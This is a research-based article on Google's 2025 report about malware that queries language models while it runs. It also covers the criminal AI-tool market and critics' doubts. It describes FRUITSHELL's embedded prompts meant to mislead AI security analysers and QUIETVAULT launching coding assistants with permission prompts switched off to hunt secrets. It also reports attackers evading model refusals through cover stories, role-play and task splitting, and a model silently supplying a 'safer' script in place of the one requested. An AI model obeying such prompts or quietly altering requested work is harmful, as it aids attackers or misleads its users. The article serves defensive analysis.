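# Google's November 2025 report on malware that queries language models while it runs

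## What Google reported and how the five malware families work

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks state-backed and criminal hackers. On 5 November 2025 it published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which describes five malware families with "novel AI capabilities". While running on a victim's machine, four of them send requests to a language model, an AI system that produces text or code in reply to a written prompt. The fifth, FRUITSHELL, does not query a model but contains text that could mislead AI-based security products.

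The report updates a January 2025 study, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, in which GTIG found hackers using Gemini, Google's language model, to do ordinary work faster and not to do anything new. Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, noted on the day the November report was published that other researchers had for several years found hackers using AI more to improve phishing lures, the messages that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password, than to make malware. In November GTIG announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". It calls the technique "just-in-time" AI, meaning that the malware obtains some of its code or commands from a model at the moment of use instead of carrying them from the start. GTIG also called this malware "still nascent" and labelled each family either "experimental" or "observed in operations". Google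 Threat Intelligence Group continued the series with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February 2026.

Malware is software written to spy on, steal from or damage other people's computers. Security products look for it in two main ways. Signature detection compares a file with fixed patterns, such as stretches of code from earlier malware. Attackers evade it through obfuscation, rewriting code so that it looks different but does the same thing. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, including which files it opens, which commands it starts and which servers it contacts. Obfuscation is much less effective against this method. Roedig, Murphy and Ryan used AI to produce variants of malicious shell scripts, which are common in attacks on routers and cameras. They found that the variants could evade analysis of the file alone, though their behaviour stayed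 largely the same.

A program reaches an online model through an API, an interface for software, and usually needs an API key, a credential that identifies the account. The provider can revoke that key, so malware that queries a hosted model depends on a company that may well be looking for it. The four families deal with this differently. PROMPTFLUX carries its own key, PROMPTSTEAL probably uses stolen ones, QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim already installed, and PROMPTLOCK works with a model that its operator can host.

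### PROMPTFLUX

GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that puts other software on a machine, and is written in VBScript, which Windows can run directly. When a user opens the file, the script unpacks and launches a decoy installer. The script also tries to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

The malware's AI module, which its author named "Thinking Robot", periodically sends Gemini a request for VBScript code that would help it evade antivirus software. The request specifies only code, so that the script can use the reply without a person reading it. It uses a tag that always selects the current stable release of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that the retirement of one version would not break the malware. The script logs each reply in a text file. The design then calls for another function to update the script's own code, and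 for the new version to go into the Startup folder, from which Windows launches programs when a user logs in.

That last step does not happen in the samples with the Thinking Robot module, because the author has commented out the self-update function, so the computer skips it. The module fetches and records evasive code but does not use it. GTIG's summary table still lists regeneration as the family's primary capability, which is best read as a description of the design.

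GTIG found several variations, one of which asks Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code. The prompt gives the model the role of an obfuscation specialist and requires each new version to keep the decoy installer, the API key and the rewriting instructions, so that every copy could produce the next one. If this worked reliably, a signature taken from one copy might well fail to match the copy made an hour later. But the script would still have to contact Gemini every hour, which is conspicuous. Steve Miller, GTIG's technical lead for AI threats, said in The Register's *Attackers abuse Gemini AI to develop ‘Thinking Robot’ malware* (2025) that it is exceedingly rare for a Visual Basic script to call an AI provider's API, and that oddities like this help defenders decide what to investigate.

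Miller also said that GTIG found the samples on VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus engines scan it, and that the author seemed to be using the site to test how many engines raised an alarm. This fits GTIG's other evidence that the malware was still in development, such as the unfinished features and a built-in limit on calls to Gemini. GTIG labels PROMPTFLUX "experimental" and says that its current form cannot compromise a victim's device or network. GTIG could not identify the author, although the file names resemble those that financially motivated criminals use to lure a wide range of people. Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets, and says it has since strengthened Gemini's ability to refuse such requests.

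### PROMPTSTEAL

PROMPTSTEAL was used in attacks on Ukrainian government bodies. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) learned of emails circulating among them, according to its report *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). The attackers posed as a representative of the relevant ministry and sent the emails from an account they had broken into. The attachment, a ZIP archive with the name of a PDF document, contained a Windows program written in Python, which CERT-UA called LAMEHUG and GTIG tracks as PROMPTSTEAL.

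PROMPTSTEAL contains fixed requests in plain English. One is for commands that gather information about the computer (hardware, running processes, services, network connections) and save it to a text file. Another is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into a single folder. The program sends these requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. The model replies with a one-line Windows command. PROMPTSTEAL runs the command without checking it and uploads the results to a server the attackers control.

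Because the requests are static, the model only translates English into Windows commands and does not decide what to steal. Generating the commands at run time keeps them out of the file, where a signature could match them. It also makes the malware less reliable, since it would run a faulty command without checking it.

Some versions pose as an AI image generator. GTIG describes one that guides the user through making a picture while it queries Hugging Face in the background. The disguise lures the user and gives the program a plausible reason to contact an AI platform. GTIG thinks the attackers probably used stolen API tokens for these queries.

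Google attributes PROMPTSTEAL without qualification to APT28, a hacking group that the American and British governments place in Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28 with only moderate confidence, and its parent agency, SSSCIP, repeated that wording in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of hacking techniques, treats LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same malware and also attributes it to APT28, but it relies on earlier reports and adds no independent evidence.

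GTIG labels the program "observed in operations" and says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Newer samples added obfuscation and changed how the program communicates with its command-and-control server, which sends it orders and receives stolen data. The developers evidently thought the program worth more effort. Google does not say in its report how many victims there were or which documents the attackers obtained.

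### QUIETVAULT

The November report describes QUIETVAULT in a single table row, as a JavaScript program that steals credentials for GitHub, where developers store code, and NPM, where they download JavaScript packages. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* identifies QUIETVAULT as the malicious code that attackers slipped into Nx in August 2025. That incident made the malware important, but the table row does not mention it.

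Nx is a tool for building and testing software, and its packages have more than five million downloads a week, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, traces the break-in to an automated workflow in the project's GitHub repository. The workflow inserted the titles of proposed code changes into a command without checking them, so an outsider could run commands by writing them into a title. The maintainers had removed the workflow from the main branch, but it remained on an outdated branch, which they believe the attacker targeted. The attacker stole the token used to publish Nx packages. Google Cloud dates the exploit to 24 August. Eight poisoned versions of the main package were published on the evening of 26 August, US Eastern time, and stayed available for about four hours.

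QUIETVAULT ran automatically when someone installed or updated to one of these versions. Like ordinary credential stealers, it first collected GitHub and NPM tokens and the computer's environment variables, which often hold passwords. It then checked for three AI assistants that developers use from the command line, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts switched off and gave it a written prompt to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets and list their locations. The malware then used GitHub's own command-line tool to publish what it had gathered in a new public repository under the victim's name.

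The attacker changed the wording of the task at least twice during those hours. An early version listed file names typical of cryptocurrency wallets and keys. A later one presented the search as an authorised penetration test (a security check with the owner's consent), and another described a search for configuration files. The security company Wiz compared the results in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and found that mentioning penetration testing made the models refuse more often.

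Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked and more than 2,000 distinct verified secrets. Almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the repositories down. The attackers then used such tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

The AI search contributed little of this. About half the victims had one of the assistants installed, and many of those installations lacked credit or a working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that reached it. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini stays within the current project's folder by default. In many other cases, the assistant searched only the Nx directory and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz examined about 20,000 files from it and found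 fewer than 100 distinct working secrets.

Google Cloud describes a company where an employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin and so ran QUIETVAULT, which stole a GitHub token. A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used that access to reach the company's Amazon cloud account, and had full administrator rights there within 72 hours. It copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. QUIETVAULT did try an AI-assisted search on the employee's machine, but the attack chain began with the GitHub token, which ordinary code can collect. The label "observed in operations" fits QUIETVAULT as a whole, but is much less informative about its AI component.

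### PROMPTLOCK

PROMPTLOCK is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) found samples for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal in August 2025 and announced the program as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had not seen it used in an attack and correctly guessed that it was a proof of concept (code that shows a technique is possible) or unfinished work. On 3 September ESET added that researchers behind an academic study had contacted it, and New York University confirmed that the program was its own. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the study's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, where none of the major antivirus engines flagged it. iTnews' *Academic researchers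 created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the upload carried no clear sign of its academic origin and that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) makes PROMPTLOCK the best documented of the five. The program contains written instructions and an interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language, but no finished attack code. In four phases, it surveys the machine, picks out files that look sensitive, chooses between stealing, encrypting and destroying them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. For most steps, the model writes a Lua script, the program runs it in memory, and the model checks the log to determine whether the script worked. If it failed, the model gets corrective feedback and tries again. Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTLOCK feeds information about the victim back to the model and acts on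 the answer.

Because Raz and colleagues phrased each step as a request that looks legitimate by itself and never gave the models the whole plan, they did not need tricks to get past the safeguards. They chose open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, partly because a commercial provider would block the requests and revoke the API key. The models ran on a separate server with two graphics processors, so the victim's computer did not need to be powerful.

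The team planted ten sensitive files among a few hundred others on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and ran the test ten times in each setting. The smaller model identified 63 per cent of the sensitive files on average and the larger one 69 per cent, with much weaker results on the controller. Encryption worked in 85 per cent of runs and destruction in 95 per cent. The larger model often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files and succeeded in only 10 to 40 per cent of runs, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for the smaller one. These results are respectable for a prototype, but the test started from a machine that the attacker had already entered. Raz and colleagues left out infection, spreading to other machines and evading security software, which are much of what real ransomware crews have to do.

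GTIG labels PROMPTLOCK "experimental" and notes that it is a proof of concept, but does not mention the university. The omission matters because the report opens with a claim about what adversaries are deploying, and PROMPTLOCK shows only what is feasible.

### FRUITSHELL

FRUITSHELL is a publicly available reverse shell, a program that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's server and carry out the commands it receives. It uses PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows administration. Some security products now use language models to analyse suspicious files, and FRUITSHELL's only link with AI is a set of fixed prompts in its code meant to steer those models away from detecting or analysing it. GTIG lists FRUITSHELL as "observed in operations" but does not report whether the prompts have ever worked.

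Of the five families, only PROMPTFLUX is meant to rewrite itself, and its developer had switched that function off in the samples with the Thinking Robot module. The subheading on Geller's article overstated the finding when it said Google had discovered at least five families that "use AI to reinvent themselves".

| Family | Model queried | Purpose of the AI component | GTIG's status label |
|---|---|---|---|
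| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rewrite the malware to avoid signature detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | Supply Windows commands that collect system data and documents | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, if installed by the victim | Search the disk for further secrets | Observed in operations |
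| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b in ESET's samples | Write the scripts that steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| FRUITSHELL | None | Mislead AI-based security products | Observed in operations |

Much of the rest of the November report covers a growing underground market for AI tools and people who typed requests into Gemini. Some of these users got past refusals with a cover story. An actor with links to China asked for weaknesses in a system it had already compromised, and Gemini refused. The actor got useful answers after posing as an entrant in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition with legal targets. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros posed as a student with a final project. While asking for help with a script, it revealed the address of its command-and-control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Other state groups made more routine requests.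 North Korean hackers had Gemini write lures in Spanish and research cryptocurrency wallets, China's APT41 wanted help with C++ and Go code, and Iran's APT42 tried to build a tool that would turn plain questions into searches of personal data that appeared stolen, such as who owns a phone number or where someone has travelled. GTIG wrote that several of these cases resembled what it had found in January.

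## The case that the report marked a new phase

Google's argument depends on when an attack uses the language model. In January 2025 GTIG had found hackers using Gemini before attacks, for ordinary work such as research and coding. In November it wrote that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Malware that gets code or commands from a model after reaching the victim's machine can do things nobody wrote into it in advance. Google treats such malware as a different kind of threat from malware that a model only helped someone write.

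Google made this claim more strongly to some audiences than to others. Sandra Joyce (2025), vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for Google Cloud's customers, that hackers were "experimenting with deploying" malware that queries language models in active operations. In the next sentence she announced a new phase, "shifting from experimentation to wider takeup of tools". In a short public post, Google wrote only of "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations".

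In the report, GTIG called the technique "still nascent", described some of the implementations as experimental, and presented them as "an early indicator of how threats are evolving". It also wrote that it was "only now starting to see this type of activity" and expected more of it. So the claim is partly a forecast and partly an observation that malware of this kind exists and that attackers have used some of it. Of the four families that query a model, two had reached victims by November 2025, which is weak evidence that "wider takeup" was already happening. Joyce's sentence is easier to defend if "tools" includes chatbots and the products on criminal forums, but then it is no longer mainly about malware that queries a model.

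The forecast also has a broad and a narrow version. GTIG expected attackers to commonly use AI of all kinds, and by September 2026 its researchers thought this had happened. The headline of Woollacott (2026) is *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, but the full quotation adds "in some capacity", which would cover a hacker who has a chatbot correct an email. The narrow forecast, that more malware would query models while running, needs separate evidence.

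GTIG announced further shifts after the report, so it is hard to say when the new phase began, and the change was probably gradual. In February 2026 GTIG reported no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI techniques in malware, and its chief analyst, John Hultquist (2026), wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* of attackers who "experiment and slowly incorporate AI". By May GTIG described a transition from nascent use to "industrial-scale application", and in November 2026 its headline said that AI agents had taken threat activity across "a significant threshold".

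### Arguments from the malware

PROMPTSTEAL is Google's best evidence of a new phase. It was the first malware that GTIG saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28 used it against Ukrainian government bodies, even though the group has long experience of writing malware and hardly needs a model to produce Windows commands. The malware's developers kept working on it, so this was probably more than a single trial.

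The case marks a new phase only if the attackers kept using the technique because it helped them. GTIG gives no evidence of this, such as stolen documents that fixed commands would have missed. If the argument is about state hackers, the attribution to APT28 must also be right, and Ukraine's CERT-UA was only moderately confident of it. GTIG may also have missed earlier cases if it wasn't looking where they occurred.

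Google also argues that this kind of malware is harder to detect by signature. A scanner that inspects a file before it runs has less to match if the malicious code arrives from a model only after the program starts. Models also tend to vary their answers, so two victims may receive different code. PROMPTFLUX was meant to go further by replacing its whole file.

This requires generated code that varies a good deal and still works every time, and it requires that the unchanging parts of the malware do not give it away. A program that queries a model has to carry its written request, a way to send it and usually an API key, and a defender can write a signature for any of these. PROMPTSTEAL's English instructions are as fixed as ordinary code. The argument is strongest for organisations that rely on scanning files. Defenders who monitor behaviour can still look for a program that gathers every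 office document into one folder, whether a person or a model wrote the command.

The malware's network traffic may be harder to spot. Joyce told customers that the new malware could "receive commands from AI models" instead of from traditional command-and-control servers. Defenders commonly block addresses they know attackers use, and they are likely to block a command-and-control server once someone finds it. A company whose staff use Gemini or Hugging Face cannot easily block either service.

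Criminals have exploited the good reputation of AI services in other ways too. In December 2025 GTIG saw them get chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a malicious command as the solution. They published the conversation using the chatbots' sharing feature and bought advertisements that led people to it. Victims saw the instructions on the real website of ChatGPT, Gemini or another well-known service.

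Malware gets the same cover only where people on the network often use the same AI service and the defender does not check which program is connecting to it. Steve Miller remarked that Visual Basic scripts hardly ever call an AI provider, so a defender who checks can easily spot one that does. A model also replaces only part of a command-and-control server. PROMPTSTEAL still sent what it stole to the attackers' server, and its requests to the model were fixed, so the attackers could not use the model to give it new orders. Joyce wrote that the program also asked the model for commands to send the data out, but the two prompts GTIG published ask only for commands that collect information and copy documents.

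Google also argues that models can't reliably refuse malicious requests, because the text of a request usually doesn't show its purpose. An office administrator, for example, might well want a command that copies all documents into one folder. GTIG made this point in November about hackers who posed as contestants in a hacking competition, whose questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. It repeated the point in February 2026 about a later malware family, HONESTCUE, whose prompts would probably not seem malicious without the surrounding malware. The New York University team behind PROMPTLOCK relied on the same weakness when it split an attack into steps that each looked legitimate.

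This works only if the job can be divided into innocent-looking pieces and the provider judges each piece separately. PROMPTFLUX fails the first condition because its prompts openly request help evading antivirus software. The second depends partly on the provider, which can examine everything an account has sent and close the account, as Google did with the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. An attacker who runs an open model avoids this supervision but has to find a machine to run it on.

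### The criminal market

The remaining argument is that AI tools on criminal forums let less skilled people carry out attacks. GTIG listed this among its key findings, writing that the tools were "lowering the barrier to entry for less sophisticated actors", and Joyce repeated the claim to customers. The trade publication Euro Security went further in *Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Attackers*, writing that people with limited technical skill can now carry out complex attacks that only expert groups or states could once manage.

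The argument holds if the tools work as their sellers promise and if the buyers could not have done the same with an ordinary chatbot or an older hacking kit. GTIG's evidence comes from English- and Russian-language underground forums, where it follows advertisements and discussions about AI. It sorted what the sellers offered into six capabilities:

| Advertised capability | What a buyer would use it for |
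|---|---|
| Deepfake and image generation | Making lures, or passing the identity checks that financial companies run on customers |
| Malware generation | Writing malware for a particular purpose or improving existing malware |
| Phishing kits and support | Writing engaging lures or sending phishing emails to more people |
| Research and reconnaissance | Looking up and summarising security concepts and general topics |
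| Technical support and code generation | Learning new skills, writing code and working faster |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Finding public research on security flaws or searching for existing flaws |

Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as an aid to phishing, which was already a common use of AI among hackers. None of the six advertised capabilities involves malware that queries a model while it runs. A thriving trade in these tools would therefore support Google's broad claim about AI and crime much better than its claim about a new type of malware.

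The sellers had copied the business methods of legitimate AI companies. They promoted their products as a way to make work more efficient and offered guidance to prospective customers. Many developers put advertisements in a free version and charged a subscription for more features, such as image generation and access through an API or the chat platform Discord. GTIG concluded from these practices that the market had "matured" in 2025.

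An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that someone is offering a tool and what they claim it can do, and sellers there have an incentive to exaggerate. How many people bought the tool, whether it worked, and whether anyone used it to break into a computer can't be learned from the advertisement. GTIG's report gives no sales figures and does not trace any attack to a tool from these forums.

Other companies that watch the forums disagree about how developed the market is. Trellix, a security company, considers the debate "largely settled" because in the first half of 2026 it found services with pricing tiers, support channels, regular updates and sometimes customer reviews. Of these, the reviews come closest to evidence of results, though a seller could easily write them. Rapid7 found a volatile, hyped market in which some services were useful and others were public models repackaged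 at inflated prices, but it still considered the demand real. Sophos researchers noticed a "knowledge gap" among forum users, who asked one another for help with basics such as setup and access. People who need that much help have not yet gained much from the lower barrier to entry, although their questions suggest that beginners are trying to get in.

Google's own findings from February 2026 suggest that "matured" overstates how far the technology had developed. An underground toolkit called Xanthorox was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could generate malware, ransomware and phishing content on its own. GTIG found that it had no custom model and ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. The operators had connected these products to open-source programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard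 way of giving models access to outside tools. Despite the promise of privacy, customers' requests went to companies that look for abuse, and Google disabled the accounts it identified.

GTIG concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models, rely on established ones and "have not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tooling". It had found a tool advertised as offering autonomous agents, but had not seen anyone use such abilities in an attack. Criminal AI tools had matured mainly in how they were sold. This does not defeat the argument about skill, because a buyer of Xanthorox still got a capable commercial model that someone else had already jailbroken, and may not have cared who trained it.

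### Stolen and resold access

If criminals depend on commercial models, they need a steady supply of accounts and keys. In February GTIG described a black market in API keys, many of them stolen through weaknesses in open-source AI tools. In May it reported that state hackers and criminals were using more elaborate methods. They register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and pool many accounts behind an intermediary that passes requests on to the model. This saves money and makes it harder for a provider to tell who is asking for what. GTIG attributed such methods to two China-linked hacking groups, one of which had pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

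The trade grew during 2026. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes criminals who hijack accounts and exploit trial credits to resell the access at a profit. His employer, the identity-security company Okta, found discounts of 70 to 90 per cent off subscription prices. Long Yue, who covered a Financial Times interview with Hultquist for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in September 2026, reported discounts of up to 97 per cent and sellers who promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. GTIG found that average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during the year, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, but stolen accounts could still be much cheaper than subscriptions.

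Some thieves target companies' cloud accounts and leave the victims with the bill, a practice called LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's *LLMjacking* (2026), citing Google's research, reports that some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a single day and some lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. The work has also become specialised. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that some groups break in while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen access, measure each customer's use and resell it. According to David, Google thinks that stolen keys supply one such service, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use.

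This is better evidence of demand than forum advertisements are, because the victims' bills record real use. But much of that use may have nothing to do with hacking. Okta notes that people in China often cannot get direct access to the leading American models, and some buy it on this market. Pogorelec (2026) reports a clearer link to attacks in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*. The security company Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys.

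Resale also weakens key revocation, one of the main defences against malware that queries a hosted model. Revoking one key in a large pool may barely affect the attacker, whose next request goes through another account. Once on a victim's machine, malware that carries a single fixed key, as PROMPTFLUX does, still loses access to the model when the provider revokes that key. GTIG recommends that providers counter pooled accounts by looking for network data associated with the intermediaries.

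## The case that the report overstated novelty and danger

Critics of the November report mostly accept that the malware exists, but they dispute how new it was and how much it helped attackers. O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, quotes Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, who called the discoveries "pretty minor" and advised "reining in the hysteria".

### Earlier malware of the same kind

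Scholes (2026) points out in *AI malware* that polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code so that copies look different, has existed for decades. Her article draws on an interview with Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017. Hutchins said that AI does not even make such code easier to build. Criminals already sell tools that do this very well, so in his view they have no reason to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI". Finch (2026) published the full transcript of the interview.

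This objection applies to PROMPTFLUX, the only one of the five families meant to rewrite itself. The other three that query a model do so for other purposes, so they could be new only in getting code or instructions from a model during an attack. Researchers had built malware that did this more than two years before Google's report.

In March 2023 the security company HYAS (2023) released BlackMamba, a proof of concept for a keylogger, which records what a user types. The program starts out harmless, asks a language model for the keylogging code while it runs, and adds the reply to itself, so it needs no command-and-control server to deliver that code. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* describes a similar demonstration by CyberArk Labs, which carried a Python interpreter and could ask ChatGPT for new modules at intervals.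 Even then, some specialists saw little new in such malware. In an IBM article from about 2024, Kosinski quotes Kevin Henson, who analyses malware for the company, as saying that defenders had already met malware that hid in memory and changed its code.

MalTerminal is a closer precedent, because its author may have meant to use it. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, presented it in September 2025. While running, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell. According to The Hacker News (2025), SentinelLABS dated it to before November 2023 and found no evidence that anyone had deployed it. It may have been another proof of concept, or a tool for authorised security testing.

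Google did not find the first malware of this kind that anyone had conceived or built, and where it worded its claims carefully, it did not say that it had. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that "for the first time, GTIG has identified" malware that uses language models during execution, and called PROMPTSTEAL its own "first observation" of such malware in a live operation. Neither BlackMamba nor MalTerminal contradicts this, since nobody is known to have used them in an attack. But the heading over the first of those sentences refers to the "First Use" of the technique in malware, without limiting the claim to what GTIG had seen. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google said it had found the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in a real attack. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout drew the distinction more clearly when he told O'Flaherty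 that this was not the first AI-enabled malware but was the first to show AI at work inside an attack.

Even the case Google called a first had been public for months, since CERT-UA had already described PROMPTSTEAL. ESET had also announced PROMPTLOCK, and the Nx break-in was well known. By September, The Hacker News was presenting PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK as examples of an emerging category. Of the four families that query a model, only PROMPTFLUX seems to have been news in November.

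### Weaknesses of malware that queries a model

Unlike malware that contains its own commands, malware that queries a hosted model has to get a request out of the victim's network and present a key that the provider still accepts. The model then has to return an answer that works rather than a refusal. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty that this dependence makes such malware "distinctly more prone to failure". He added that new infections would not work because Google had already disabled the keys, and that this made the strategy a weak one for future malware.

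Sancho's point about keys holds for PROMPTFLUX, but he wrongly described all the samples as calling Gemini. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, uses Hugging Face tokens, which Google cannot revoke.

Defenders can also search for the keys and prompts. Alex Delamotte and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS explain how they did this in *LABScon25 Replay*. They wrote pattern-matching rules for particular providers' keys, since OpenAI's, for example, contain a recognisable encoded identifier. They also searched programs for text structured like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether the prompt looked malicious. In a year of VirusTotal uploads, they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

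Most of those files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key alone is therefore a poor sign of malware, so the method relies heavily on checking the prompt too. But it did uncover MalTerminal, which nobody had noticed before. Google found PROMPTFLUX in a similar way, by searching VirusTotal for code that called Gemini, as Axios reports.

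Attackers can make these searches harder. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a version of PROMPTSTEAL that stores its request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A search for plain English would miss the request, but Base64 is easy to reverse, so a defender who expects it can decode the text and search again.

### Unreliable code

PROMPTFLUX may fail even with a working key. Gee cited a LinkedIn post, since partly redacted, in which Hutchins pointed out that the malware has no built-in method for evading antivirus software and only prompts Gemini to provide one. "Gemini doesn't know how to evade AV," Gee said, concluding that the malware does not work. That conclusion is too strong, because code only has to look different to evade a signature, and Roedig, Murphy and Ryan got past file analysis with AI-generated variants. A better objection is that PROMPTFLUX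 has no way of learning. GTIG describes no step in which the script checks whether a new version escapes detection or gives Gemini the name of the security product it has to evade.

Hutchins later tested models himself, sometimes pretending to know less than he did. When he posed as a beginner, he mostly got malware that did not work. When he posed as moderately skilled, he got working code that relied on common techniques, which security products are most likely to recognise. With his full expertise, he could do his usual work somewhat faster but found no new technique. Finch gives no counts for these trials, so the results are one expert's impression.

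*The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) describes tests by the security company Netskope, which first asked two OpenAI models for a script that would hide inside a Windows process and shut down security software. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied. GPT-4 refused at first, but wrote the script after the testers gave it the role of a penetration-testing tool. That test showed only that the models would write such code.

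To find out whether generated code works, Netskope chose a smaller task. Analysts often study malware on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can easily reset, and malware often checks for one so that it can stay inactive. The models had to write a Python script that recognises a virtual machine. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer. Netskope scored the results out of 20 in three environments:

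| Environment | Correct answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware Workstation, a common program for running virtual machines | Virtual | 10 | 12 |
| Amazon WorkSpaces, a desktop hosted in the cloud | Virtual | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary physical computer | Not virtual | 18 | 18 |

The good scores on the physical computer are weak evidence that the scripts work, because a script that always answered "not virtual" would have scored 20 there. The scripts nearly always failed on the cloud desktop.

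Errors like these make an attack more likely to fail the more steps it has. If each of five steps works half the time, independently of the others, the attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 59 per cent of the time. Malware can improve these odds by retrying, as PROMPTLOCK does when a script fails. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever it receives, but it requests code that is much easier to write than what Netskope requested, so its failure rate was probably lower.

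Netskope's main results were also out of date when it published them. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 scored 18 out of 20 on the cloud desktop, where GPT-4 had scored 3, but it was harder to misuse. When testers asked for the script that would shut down security software, GPT-5 supplied a "safer" version that did not do what they wanted, rather than refusing. Malware that runs the model's answers unchecked might not detect the substitution. Newer models therefore make safeguards a bigger concern for attackers, even as faulty code becomes less of a problem.

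### Behaviour that stays the same

Hutchins's main argument about danger is that rewriting code does not change what the code does. Security companies moved to behavioural detection because attackers could defeat a signature by changing a few bytes, so he thinks it hardly matters how often malware rewrites itself. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples and similarly concluded in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

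Critics also cited detection rates. Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4, a security training company, told O'Flaherty that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because scanner companies had known about both programs for months by then. No major scanner flagged PROMPTLOCK when the New York University team first uploaded it. Many scanners also still missed each program.

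### What the model added to PROMPTSTEAL

PROMPTSTEAL's request for system information shows how little a model can contribute. The request always asks for a single line of Windows commands that list the computer's hardware, processes, services and network details and save them to a file. Windows has built-in commands for all of this, so a programmer could have written the line once and put it in the malware. PROMPTSTEAL instead sends the request to Hugging Face, waits for Qwen's answer, runs it and uploads the file. If every step works, the attackers receive much the same information as a prewritten line would have given them.

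By querying a model, the attackers kept the commands out of the file and got wording that could vary between victims. But they also needed an internet connection to Hugging Face and a token that still worked, and they risked getting a faulty command from the model. The request has to specify commands only, because a sentence of explanation in the reply could break the command.

The varied wording may have been more useful than the critics allow, because some behavioural rules look for particular commands. Splunk links PROMPTSTEAL to a rule that raises an alarm when someone uses WMIC, a Windows administration tool, to look up the processor. That rule would miss a command from the model that used another tool for the same job, but a rule that looks for the result of the commands would still work. A programmer could also vary the wording without a model by storing several versions of the command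 and choosing one at random.

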